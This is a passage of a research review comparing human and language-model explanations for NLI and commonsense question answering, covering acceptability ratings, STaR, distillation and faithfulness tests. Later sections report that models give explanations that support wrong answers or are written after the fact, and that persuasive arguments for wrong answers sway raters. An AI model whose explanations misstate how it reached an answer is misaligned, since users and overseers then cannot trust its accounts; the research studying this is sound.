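| Acceptable overall | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

ECQA's explanations add more information than GPT-3's and support the answer better, yet raters found GPT-3's more acceptable. Across all the explanations, acceptability correlated at 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the answer and only 0.05 with new information. GPT-3's advantage over ECQA therefore seems to come in good part from its clean, short sentences. On e-SNLI, where the human explanations are about as grammatical as GPT-3's, raters found the human ones clearly more acceptable.

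The ranking can differ when the criterion is usefulness. Sun and colleagues found generated explanations less useful than crowdsourced ones, both for helping people understand an answer and for training models.

### A filter trained on human judgments

GPT-3 can sometimes write a better explanation than its most probable one. For each item, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected its most probable explanation and four random samples. All three raters accepted at least one of the five for 82% of the CommonsenseQA test questions and 52% of the SNLI pairs, but identifying an acceptable explanation was difficult.

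They collected yes-or-no judgments of whether explanations for about 1,000 more items per task were acceptable, and trained T0-3B, a model based on T5, as a filter to predict those judgments. All three raters accepted the filter's first choice for 60% of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 52% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. On SNLI, the figures were 39% and 32%. On CommonsenseQA, a version of the filter given the explanation without the question scored 47%, compared with 31% for a random choice, so the wording alone partly predicts what raters will accept.

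The filter also improved the content. On CommonsenseQA questions where it rejected the most probable explanation, the average rating for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and for support from 0.5 to 0.9, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. These ratings are better evidence of good explanations than the preference for GPT-3's explanations over CoS-E's. The 70% preference over ECQA is less reliable, because the workers' agreement about individual items was only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

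Judging explanations is also cheaper than writing them. Workers earned 20 cents per task for judging five explanations, and the training data required about 3,000 tasks for each of the two datasets. That comes to roughly $600 per dataset, excluding qualifying tests, platform fees and the cost of running GPT-3.

### When the model explains its own answer

When a user asks a model a question, the model gives its own answer and an explanation for it. Ye and Durrett (2022) studied this situation in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, and their results were much less encouraging. They checked whether an explanation was factual, meaning that it didn't contradict the input, and whether it was consistent, meaning that it supported the answer.

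InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, sometimes contradicted its own explanations and sometimes gave explanations that supported wrong answers. In one case it correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older. On 250 e-SNLI items, 98.8% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 62% of the answers were correct. At least 92 of its 95 wrong answers therefore came with a supporting explanation, which made such support almost useless as a sign that an answer was right.

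Factuality was more informative. Ye and Durrett created an artificial task in which a program could check every explanation. A short text lists people's jobs and friends, and the question might be who hangs out with a student. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95% of its explanations were consistent but only 52% were factual. In 90% of cases, either the answer was correct and the explanation factual, or the answer was incorrect and the explanation nonfactual. They then went through the model's five most probable answers in order until they found one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

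No such check exists for e-SNLI, where explanations often depend on commonsense facts outside the text. As a rough substitute, Ye and Durrett used *v*, the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the premise, and adjusted the model's label probabilities *p*:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

Here *W* and *b* are weights learned from a few labeled examples, and softmax turns the results back into probabilities. With 128 labeled examples, accuracy was 68.5% when the adjustment used both *p*, the model's own confidence, and a crude measure of the explanation, compared with 65.4% when it used only *p*.

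### Do explanations in the prompt improve the answers?

Adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt did little to improve answers on e-SNLI for most of the models Ye and Durrett tested. Having the models explain before answering often made their answers worse.

| Model | No explanations | Explain, then answer | Answer, then explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 175 billion parameters | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
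| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, did better when it explained before answering. Its accuracy on the artificial task rose from 72.0% to 86.9%, but its gain on e-SNLI is uncertain because accuracy varied so much with the choice of examples.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared human and ChatGPT explanations in prompts. They gave five models eight worked examples each and tested them on SNLI, a paraphrase dataset and eight datasets designed so that shortcuts fail. The table shows average accuracy. The last column is for explanations ChatGPT wrote after seeing one human explanation per label.

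| Model answering | No explanations | Human explanations | ChatGPT, no human examples | ChatGPT, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3% | 53.5% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 69.7% |

ChatGPT's explanations beat human ones for all five models, but only when its prompt included a few human explanations as examples. Without them, its explanations did worse than the human ones, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. Human examples had made the same difference for GPT-3. ChatGPT's advantage also came mainly from the harder datasets. On SNLI itself, human explanations worked better for two of the five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

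Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern when they prompted GPT-4o with explanations it had written. The explanations did not improve its accuracy on SNLI, which went from 91.0% to 90.0%, but they raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on six of seven harder NLI datasets. Having the model explain every possible label before choosing one, much as NILE did, worked even better on all seven. Explanations seem to help a capable model most on items where the obvious answer is wrong, and SNLI has too few such items to show the benefit.

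### Newer comparisons of quality

By 2023, the models had improved enough to also compete with e-SNLI. He et al. had four people rate their satisfaction with 100 explanations by ChatGPT and 100 by human annotators, and three of the four preferred ChatGPT's. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) gave Flan-T5-XXL explanations to help it answer questions and found ChatGPT's about as useful as ECQA's, though an explanation can also score well on this test by merely naming the answer.

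Leakage alone may explain why a later comparison favored human explanations. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) added explanations to the input of small classifiers such as BERT, in both training and testing. On 840 e-SNLI pairs, human explanations raised accuracy by about 29 points, while explanations by four language models raised it by 8 to 19. But the researchers had told the language models not to hint at the label, and nearly all human e-SNLI explanations reveal it.

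On HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims, the result was reversed. Explanations by language models gave the small classifiers 1 to 4 points more accuracy than the human explanations, which summarize medical evidence. That difference is small compared with the variation between the classifiers.

The generated explanations lowered e-SNLI accuracy by 7 to 16 points when the classifiers were larger models, such as GPT-4o mini, that had not been trained on explanations. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the explanations conflicted with the models' own reasoning. Adding an explanation written to hide the label may also make an easy question confusing.

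*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which covers commonsense reasoning about images, found no clear loss of quality without human writers. 70.8% of explanations by language models agreed more than moderately with human ones, compared with 71.6% when the explanations could also build on human text. This agreement can show that the models' explanations are similar to human ones, but not that they are better. The researchers also used language models as judges, and left GPT-4o out of their initial experiments because such judges tend to favor their own answers.

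### Standing in for annotators

People's explanations help a language model estimate how they would divide over an NLI label. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, tested whether generated explanations could do this job. They took 341 NLI items that 100 people had labeled and for which four experts had each written explanations. A language model read an item with some explanations, and its probabilities for the three labels served as its estimate. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

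KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where *p(y)* is the share of people who chose label *y* and *q(y)* is the model's estimate. Zero means a perfect match.

| What the model read | KL, Llama 3 | KL, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The item only | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Experts' labels and explanations | 0.238 | 0.187 |
| One generated explanation for each label | 0.295 | 0.252 |
| Experts' labels and generated explanations | 0.234 | 0.192 |

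Generated explanations worked as well as human ones when people had chosen the labels. Without human labels, generated explanations helped GPT-4o slightly and made Llama 3 worse. Labels are far cheaper to collect than explanations, so generating the explanations saves money but still requires annotators.

The labels may also account for much of the result. When Chen and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from unrelated items that supported the same labels, the estimates became much worse, so the text matters. But they didn't test the labels alone, and irrelevant text can mislead a model even if relevant text adds little.

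Chen and colleagues found that human explanations were more varied. The average similarity between explanations of the same item was 0.43 when humans wrote them all, and 0.46 to 0.47 when some were replaced with Llama 3's. Oddly, generated explanations that an annotator had rejected worked at least as well for estimating disagreement as those the annotator had approved. The differences were tiny, and there was only one annotator, but explanations that all satisfy one reader may poorly predict how other readers will disagree.

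*LiTEx* found that telling a model which of the paper's eight kinds of reasoning to use brought its explanations closer to human ones. Prompts with highlighted words did not, and they made the explanations longer.

Language models also justify labels too readily. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four models from the Llama and Qwen families to explain each possible label for 500 NLI items, and allowed them to decline if a label made no sense. Three of the models explained all three labels for essentially every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per item, whereas four human experts together had found reasons for only 1.76. The models' explanations were also longer, at 16 to 22 words compared with the experts' 14.

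Zuo and colleagues then had each model score its own explanations from 0 to 1 and discarded the low-scoring ones. Cutoffs up to about 0.8 generally brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 people, especially for the larger models. The models gave lower scores when they saw several explanations together. Llama 70B's scores averaged 0.85 when it scored its explanations one at a time and 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for an item at once.

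People who read a single explanation can't compare it with another. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), language models wrote arguments for both right and wrong answers to commonsense questions, and these arguments influenced how plausible people and other models found the answers. The models that rated the answers gave both right and wrong ones higher ratings on average when they were given an argument in favor.

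## Does training on explanations written by a language model work better?

Training on explanations written by a language model has raised accuracy more often than training on human ones. The gains on NLI and commonsense questions range from under one percentage point to more than twelve, and most of the large gains were in models that did poorly without explanations.

### When the explainer is no better than the student

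In one early test, generated explanations lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained two T5-Base models to write explanations for CommonsenseQA questions without seeing the answers, one on CoS-E and the other on ECQA. They then trained other T5-Base models to answer the questions with these explanations in the input. These models scored 44% to 46% when the test questions also came with generated explanations, while a T5-Base that used only the questions scored 57.0%.

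Sun and colleagues concluded that T5's explanations are a weaker training signal than human ones, but most of the loss in accuracy came from the explanations T5 wrote for test questions. When the models trained on T5's explanations were given human explanations at test time, their accuracy rose to 76.7% for CoS-E and 93.4% for ECQA, only two to four points below models both trained and tested on human explanations. The model that wrote the explanations was no larger than the model that used them, and it had to guess the answer itself.

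Crowd workers also found less background knowledge in T5's explanations than in the human-written ones. On 120 questions, they found some in 42% of the explanations by the ECQA-trained T5 and in 63% of ECQA's human-written explanations. For CoS-E, the figures were 38% and 46%. The figures for the human-written explanations differ from those in the earlier comparison of ECQA with CoS-E, so these judgments depend heavily on which explanations the workers are comparing.

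The models in this experiment received explanations as input but were not trained to write them. The studies that reported gains trained models to write explanations instead. They also used better explanations, which either came from a much larger model or were filtered to remove many of the bad ones.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model learn from its own explanations. They used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the 9,741 training questions of the five-choice version of CommonsenseQA. People had to write explanations for only ten worked examples. The method is a loop:

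1. **Generate.** GPT-J reads the worked examples and a training question, then writes an explanation followed by an answer.
2. **Filter.** If the answer is correct, the explanation goes into the training set.
3. **Retry with a hint.** If the answer is wrong, GPT-J sees the question again with the correct choice marked. It writes a new explanation, which goes into the training set if it ends in the correct answer.
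4. **Fine-tune.** The researchers remove the hints and train the original GPT-J on all the explanations collected in this round, as if it had written them unaided.
5. **Repeat.** The fine-tuned model generates the next round of explanations, until accuracy stops improving.

Without the hints, the model would eventually stop improving, because it learns nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong. A hint gives the model the correct answer, so it can work backward to an explanation. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Once the model is told that the answer is "grocery cart", it only has to explain why.

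The table shows accuracy on the development questions.

| Model | Share of training questions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted to answer directly | – | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, prompted to explain first | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 100% | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 86.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers alone | 100% | 73.0% |

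STaR with hints answered about 150 more of the 1,221 questions correctly than direct fine-tuning did, and it nearly matched GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large. The hints account for about 45 of those extra correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues reported the best result from their runs on these same questions, which inflates STaR's score a little, but far too little to explain a gap of 12.5 points.

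The gain depends on whether the ten worked examples stay in the input during fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues kept them in. When they removed the examples, STaR scored 60.9% with the filter alone, less than one point above direct fine-tuning, and 69.9% with hints added.

The hints helped even though Lee and colleagues found harm from reasoning written to reach a known answer. The difference may be that they saw this harm in math, not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and that only about a tenth of STaR's training explanations came from hints.

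The filter checks only the answer. With five choices, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and its explanation then goes into the training set however bad it is. Zelikman and colleagues found that many explanations with correct answers were circular. For the hamburger question, a made-up example would be "The answer must be something people try to do while eating with friends. People try to have fun while eating with friends." They also tried sampling more varied explanations instead of giving hints, but more of the correct answers then came with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. They expected the same problem on yes-or-no questions, where guesses are right half the time. NLI, with three labels, would fall in between.

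In a study with 20 crowd workers, participants were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to the human-written ones in CoS-E. Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not as evidence that GPT-J explains as well as a person.

### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, the explanations come from a larger model. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to explain and answer each training item. They then trained T5 to answer and to explain as two separate tasks, as in Hase and colleagues' MT-RE design. The loss is

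L = L_label + λ · L_explanation,

where λ sets how much the explanations count. T5 doesn't need to write an explanation at test time, so the finished model answers as quickly as an ordinary one.

The table gives the accuracy of T5-Base after training on all the available data. ANLI is the NLI dataset that people wrote to fool models.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
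| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% |
| Explanation and label as one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% |
| Separate tasks, explanations by GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% |
| Separate tasks, explanations by PaLM | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Treating label prediction and explanation writing as separate tasks mattered more than the source of the explanations. When the model produced the label and explanation in one output, training on PaLM's explanations did not improve accuracy on ANLI and slightly lowered it on CommonsenseQA.

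Hsieh and colleagues emphasize that explanations reduce the amount of training data needed. T5-Base trained with explanations on 12.5% of e-SNLI, 25% of ANLI, or 75% of CommonsenseQA beat a T5-Base trained on all of the same dataset's labels without explanations. When they replaced the human labels with PaLM's, 12.5% of e-SNLI with explanations was again enough to beat training on all of PaLM's labels without them.

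The e-SNLI figure is much less impressive than it sounds because the baseline is low. Wiegreffe and colleagues and Hase and colleagues both got 91.0% from T5-Base with labels alone, better than any result in the table. Hase and colleagues got 88.1% with a tenth of the labels and no explanations, so explanations need to add very little to match 88.4% with an eighth of the data. The baseline is probably low because Hsieh and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps of 64 examples, barely more than one pass through e-SNLI.

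The ANLI result is more convincing. The training set has only about 17,000 items, so the same number of steps amounts to almost 40 passes over it. The six-point gain is an average over four runs. The 1.1-point gain on CommonsenseQA is about 13 questions.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, got similarly small gains on CommonsenseQA with GPT-3 as the explainer. They showed GPT-3 seven worked examples and collected explanations in three ways:

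- GPT-3 explained and then answered, and they kept the explanation only if the answer was right.
- GPT-3 saw the correct answer and explained it.
- They used the first method where it succeeded and the second for the remaining questions, much like one round of STaR.

They combined each set of explanations with three ways of training T5-Base. Two were Hase and colleagues' designs, MT-RE and MT-RA. In the third, T5 learned to answer directly in one task and to explain before answering in the other. All nine combinations beat the 63.05% that T5-Base scored when trained on labels alone, but the best reached only 64.50%, or about 18 more correct answers. It used the third set of explanations and had T5 explain after answering.

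Li and colleagues contrast this with Hase and colleagues' results, where the same two designs barely helped with human explanations, and suspect that the poor quality of crowdsourced explanations is the reason. This is plausible, but the two studies used different versions of CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues also chose the weight between the two losses from nine values using the same questions on which they reported accuracy, which alone could produce part of a one-point gain. Neither they nor Hsieh and colleagues trained a matching T5 on the human explanations, so these studies don't show how much better the generated ones are.

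The gains were larger with few labels.

| Training questions | Labels only | With GPT-3's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| 400 | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| 9,741 | 63.1% | 64.5% |

When trained on 50 questions without explanations, T5-Base did little better than guessing. With explanations added, the best weights for 50 questions were 0.1 on the labels and 0.9 on the explanations. With 400 questions, the best weight on the labels rose to 0.6. So explanations are most useful when there are too few labels to learn from. But GPT-3 answered 80.6% of the questions correctly when prompted for the answer alone, so someone with 50 labels and access to GPT-3 would probably gain more by having it label thousands of other questions than by having it explain those 50.

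Larger versions of T5 improved too, though T5-3B only rose from 81.8% to 82.5%. T5-3B trained with explanations beat GPT-3, as Li and colleagues point out, but so did T5-3B trained without them. The version without explanations also beat STaR by nine points, with half as many parameters as GPT-J. STaR's large gain therefore started from a model that had learned the task rather badly from answers alone.

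### What does the student learn?

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested whether a smaller model learns to reason by imitating a larger one. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each CommonsenseQA question with its correct answer, had it write an explanation, and trained three smaller models on the results. They first varied where the explanation appeared in the training examples, then corrupted the explanation itself.

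| What the student learned to write | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Answer, then 15 key words | 71.3% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
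| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

All three students did best when the answer came before the explanation. The reasoning they wrote can't have helped them answer, since it came afterwards. With the answer first, shuffling the words of the explanation made little difference, even though a shuffled explanation has no steps to imitate. When the explanation came first, shuffling severely hurt performance, because the student had to write jumbled words and then base its answer on them.

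Wadhwa and colleagues found the key words using integrated gradients. This method raises the numbers that represent a word in small steps from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect on the model's answer. They kept the 15 words or word pieces with the largest effect, out of about 36 on average. These words, in any order, worked at least as well as the full explanation.

They also replaced random words in the explanations with a blank marker. When the answer came before the explanation, the students still benefited until more than 60% of the words were gone. When the explanation came first, the students did worse than without explanations once 60% of the words were gone.

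Two other tests rule out simpler causes of the improvement. Adding the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer hardly changed accuracy, so the student doesn't benefit just from having more text to train on or from seeing more words related to the answer. Putting meaningless tokens before the answer, which gives the model more computation before it has to answer, helped GPT-2 somewhat. But the benefit leveled off at about 11 tokens, and GPT-2 never did as well as it did with real explanations.

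Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the useful part of an explanation is a small set of words that connect the question to the answer. The explanation is therefore a label with extra information. For a question about packing food for a hike, the label is "backpack", and the explanation adds that hikers, food and carrying are related to backpacks.

The students may have learned more than the label. A shuffled sentence such as "food hikes carry on backpacks" still contains most of a fact, and commonsense questions depend more on recalling facts than on working through steps. The experiment is strong evidence that the students did not learn to reason step by step, but weaker evidence about whether they gained knowledge they could use elsewhere.

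The size of the gains also calls for some caution, because explanations may have partly made up for poor training on the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues left most training settings at their defaults because they cared only about comparisons between conditions. Trained on answers alone, their Gemma-2B scored 68.5%, while Li and colleagues' T5-Large scored 72.6% with less than half as many parameters, though the two models differ in design.

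### Why the results still conflict

Other researchers have found that putting an explanation after the answer lowers accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this with CoS-E. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) saw it in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, where they had a strong model, Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo, explain the gold labels in 34 Chinese datasets and trained Qwen1.5 models on the results. None of the tasks is e-SNLI or CommonsenseQA, but one is reading comprehension that requires common sense. The table shows the scores of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, when it answered directly.

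| Training | Reading with common sense | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 56.6 | 73.4 |
| Label, then explanation | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Separate tasks, one average loss | 51.0 | 70.5 |
| Separate tasks, separate losses | 62.8 | 77.0 |

The two versions with separate tasks differ only in how they weigh and group the examples. With one average loss, every token counts equally, so the explanations outweigh the labels, as in WT5. Shi and colleagues instead averaged the two kinds of tokens separately and added the results:

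L = (1/T_y) Σ ℓ(label tokens) + (1/T_r) Σ ℓ(explanation tokens),

where T_y and T_r are the numbers of label and explanation tokens in the batch, and ℓ is the loss for one token. The label now counts as much as the whole explanation. They also put the label and explanation of the same item into the same batch. These changes turned a loss of three points into a gain of almost four.

This fits the results of Hsieh and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who also used separate tasks and controlled their weights. It suggests that explanations often hurt because they leave the labels too little weight in training. That can't be the only reason, because Wadhwa and colleagues' student models improved with long explanations in the same output as the label.

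Of the ways to train on explanations, teaching a model to explain before it answers has had the worst results. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) tested this method on 18 datasets, including NLI and commonsense reasoning. It trained LLaMA-2-7B on explanations written by GPT-3.5, keeping only those that led to the right answer. Accuracy was lower than with training on answers alone on 11 of the datasets, but more than 40% higher on all four math datasets. Explanations generally helped more on harder tasks.

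The drop in accuracy came from the content of the model's explanations, not their length. When the researchers replaced each explanation with a blank sequence of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone. Among 100 questions that only the model trained without explanations got right, the explanation-trained model's reasoning was wrong or off topic in 75 and only repeated the problem in 23. In the other two, its reasoning supported one answer but it gave another.

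Training with explanations made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely on 12 of the 18 datasets. The researchers measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed. Someone who needs to know when to doubt a model might accept a small loss of accuracy in return for more reliable confidence.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

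The human explanations in e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA also became part of instruction-tuning mixtures such as Google's Flan. These mixtures combine many datasets, rephrased as requests, to teach a model to do what a user asks. Only a few of the datasets contain explanations, so a model's later success is weak evidence of what e-SNLI or ECQA contributed.

Shi and colleagues isolated the effect of explanations by adding them to label-only data for a mixture of their Chinese tasks. This improved performance on tasks the model hadn't trained on, to about the level of models ten times as large. Explanations may therefore help more on new tasks than on the tasks they explain.

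The training mixtures also complicate later comparisons. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* used Flan-T5 to compare ChatGPT's explanations with the human-written ones in ECQA. If Flan-T5 had already been trained on ECQA, the comparison would favor the human explanations.

Newer reasoning models mostly learn from rewards. STaR was already close to this. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a standard method of reinforcement learning in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, the model writes an explanation *r̂* and an answer *ŷ*, and training moves its weights in the direction

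E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x) ],

averaged over the explanations and answers it might write. The term 1(ŷ = y) is the reward. Every explanation that leads to a correct answer becomes more probable, and the others have no effect, just as in STaR's filter.

A later version, Quiet-STaR, has the model write short hidden explanations while it learns to predict ordinary web text. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.3% to 47.2% without training on the task. This is a gain in general ability, but 47.2% is far below the accuracy that much smaller models reach after training on CommonsenseQA questions.

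*CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) directly compares reinforcement learning with imitation on abductive reasoning, a task related to commonsense question answering in which a model has to find the most likely explanation for an observation. The researchers trained one copy of each model to imitate fixed, generated explanations and another by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. With Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning did better on every held-out task. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it did better on 9 of 11. Both copies learned to reason before answering, so the results favor reinforcement learning over imitation but don't show that either works better than training on answers alone.

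## Can a model's design or internals tie the explanation to the answer?

Narang and colleagues end the WT5 paper by calling their method "a surface-level improvement of interpretability", because the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. Nothing in the model's training prevents this.

In the example of the man inspecting a uniform, a model that answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" gets the same loss as one that compares the two sentences, as long as both reproduce the label and the worker's explanation equally well. The explanation "hypotheses with 'sleeping' in them are usually contradictions" might accurately describe how the first model chose its answer, but it would get a higher loss because no worker wrote it. Training therefore favors accurate explanations only when the basis for the model's answer happens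 to match the worker's reasons.

Using the same weights for the answer and the explanation, as WT5 does, doesn't guarantee that the two are connected. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large enough model could learn to label and to imitate explanations equally well without using shared information for both.

### Is a pipeline faithful by construction?

A pipeline seems to avoid the problem, since its second model receives only the explanation. The idea comes from tasks where the explanation is a passage from the input. For example, one model extracts "the acting was terrible" from a film review, and another classifies the review from those four words. The second model can't have used anything else in the review, so researchers call such systems faithful by construction.

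However, this guarantees only that the explanation determined the answer. It doesn't show what determined the explanation. The explainer could choose contradiction because of the word "sleeping" and then reveal that label through the explanation's wording, as Kumar and Talukdar suspect.

The other objection is that the explanation alone may not be enough to determine the answer. In tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, adding the question or sentence pair to a human explanation raised T5's accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E version 1.0 and 12.21 on version 1.11. They used human explanations so that errors in generated ones wouldn't affect the comparison. Some of the gain on version 1.11 probably comes from explanations unrelated to their questions, but the objection also applies to good explanations. People wrote the sentence about hamburgers and a good time to go with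 a question, and without that question the predictor is just matching a sentence to one of three phrases.

The small gap on e-SNLI isn't very reassuring, because nearly all of the dataset's explanations reveal the label. The dataset that best suits a pipeline is therefore also the one where an explainer can most easily pass on, in its explanation, a label it has already predicted.

### NILE's tests

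Giving the second model the input as well solves the sufficiency problem, but then the model may ignore the explanation. NILE, which writes one explanation for each label and then scores them, was meant to use both the input and the explanations. To test whether its answers depended on the explanations, Kumar and Talukdar removed parts of the scoring model's input. They also replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair. The table shows accuracy on the SNLI development set. "Extra training" means that NILE was also trained to score such mismatched explanations below the right ones.

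| Version of NILE | Everything | No explanations | Only explanations | Mismatched explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Aggregate | 91.6% | 33.8% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| Append | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Independent, extra training | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Aggregate, extra training | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

Append hardly needed the explanations. The other designs fell to chance without them, but their design made that inevitable.

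The versions without extra training still got about 88% to 90% right when the explanations came from different pairs, for example when a pair about a dog was given an explanation about a motorbike (last column). They had mostly learned to recognize which label an explanation was written to defend, and then checked that label against the premise and hypothesis. Their results with explanations alone are therefore misleading, because they make these versions look more faithful than the ones with extra training.

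With extra training, NILE's accuracy fell to about chance when its explanations were mismatched. Kumar and Talukdar wanted this result, but they acknowledge that they had trained NILE against this bias and that other biases might remain. For example, the model could check whether an explanation mentions the same things as the sentence pair and, if so, go back to relying on the explanation's style. A model that did this would pass the test without following the explanation's argument.

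Relying on explanations also lowered accuracy outside SNLI. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI to predict labels without explanations scored 79.3% on MultiNLI. NILE with extra training scored 72.9%, and versions given only the explanations scored 55% to 61%. On SNLI itself, NILE scored less than a point below the RoBERTa model.

### What a misleading explanation can show

Rajani and colleagues tested their commonsense model by rewriting the explanations for 50 questions to mislead it. One question was what buying products can lead to if a couple is having financial issues, with the choices "economic boom", "disagreements" and "being able to use". They changed the original explanation, which was just "being able to use", to "buying more will alleviate stress".

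Accuracy fell from 60% with the original explanations to 30% with misleading ones, compared with a baseline of 50%. On 50 questions, that is about five more correct answers than the baseline with the original explanations and about ten fewer with the misleading ones. Of the 35 questions the model got wrong with misleading explanations, it got about 20 right with the originals.

The change may have extended beyond the test questions, because Rajani and colleagues refer at one point to a model "trained on misleading explanations". The 60% is also far below their oracle result of 89.8%.

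Even so, a drop this large suggests that the explanations affected the answers. It doesn't show that the model followed their reasoning, since a misleading explanation can change the answer just by mentioning a wrong choice. It also doesn't show that the model needed the original explanations.

Generated explanations seem to have influenced the answers less. GPT's explanations named at least one answer choice 43% of the time, but only 21% of those explanations named the choice the model picked. Rajani and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations did more than point to an answer. It could also mean that the model often disregarded them. Crowd workers who saw an explanation without the question matched the model's answer 42% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing.

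Newer models can follow a misleading explanation even when they don't need an explanation to answer correctly. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly after writing out its reasoning, and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. They also tried inserting reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On one task, spotting anachronisms, this changed more than half of the answers for every model, even though writing out the reasoning had raised accuracy by only about one point on average.

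If a model's answer changes when researchers give it a bad explanation, then an explanation *can* change the answer. To find out whether the model's own explanation did, researchers also have to remove it and check whether the answer changes.

### Two tests of joint models

WT5 gives its answer before its explanation, so we would learn nothing about it by removing or replacing the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead tested whether a joint T5-Base model's answer and explanation depend on the same things in the input.

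Their first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the noise badly degrades one output while the other stays good, the processes that produce them can't be closely connected. They measured the effect on answers by accuracy and how many answers changed, and the effect on explanations by how much they helped a second T5 find the gold answer.

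On all three datasets, the answer and the explanation failed together. On CoS-E version 1.0, both worked until the noise variance reached 15 and had failed at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15, and its explanation supported that answer. At 20, its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger", and it no longer gave a valid answer.

This test is not very demanding. Noise that makes the question unreadable should ruin anything the model writes about it. The model also writes the explanation after the answer, so a garbled answer could spoil the explanation too. Even without noise, the explanations lowered the second T5's accuracy by about one point on e-SNLI and six on both versions of CoS-E.

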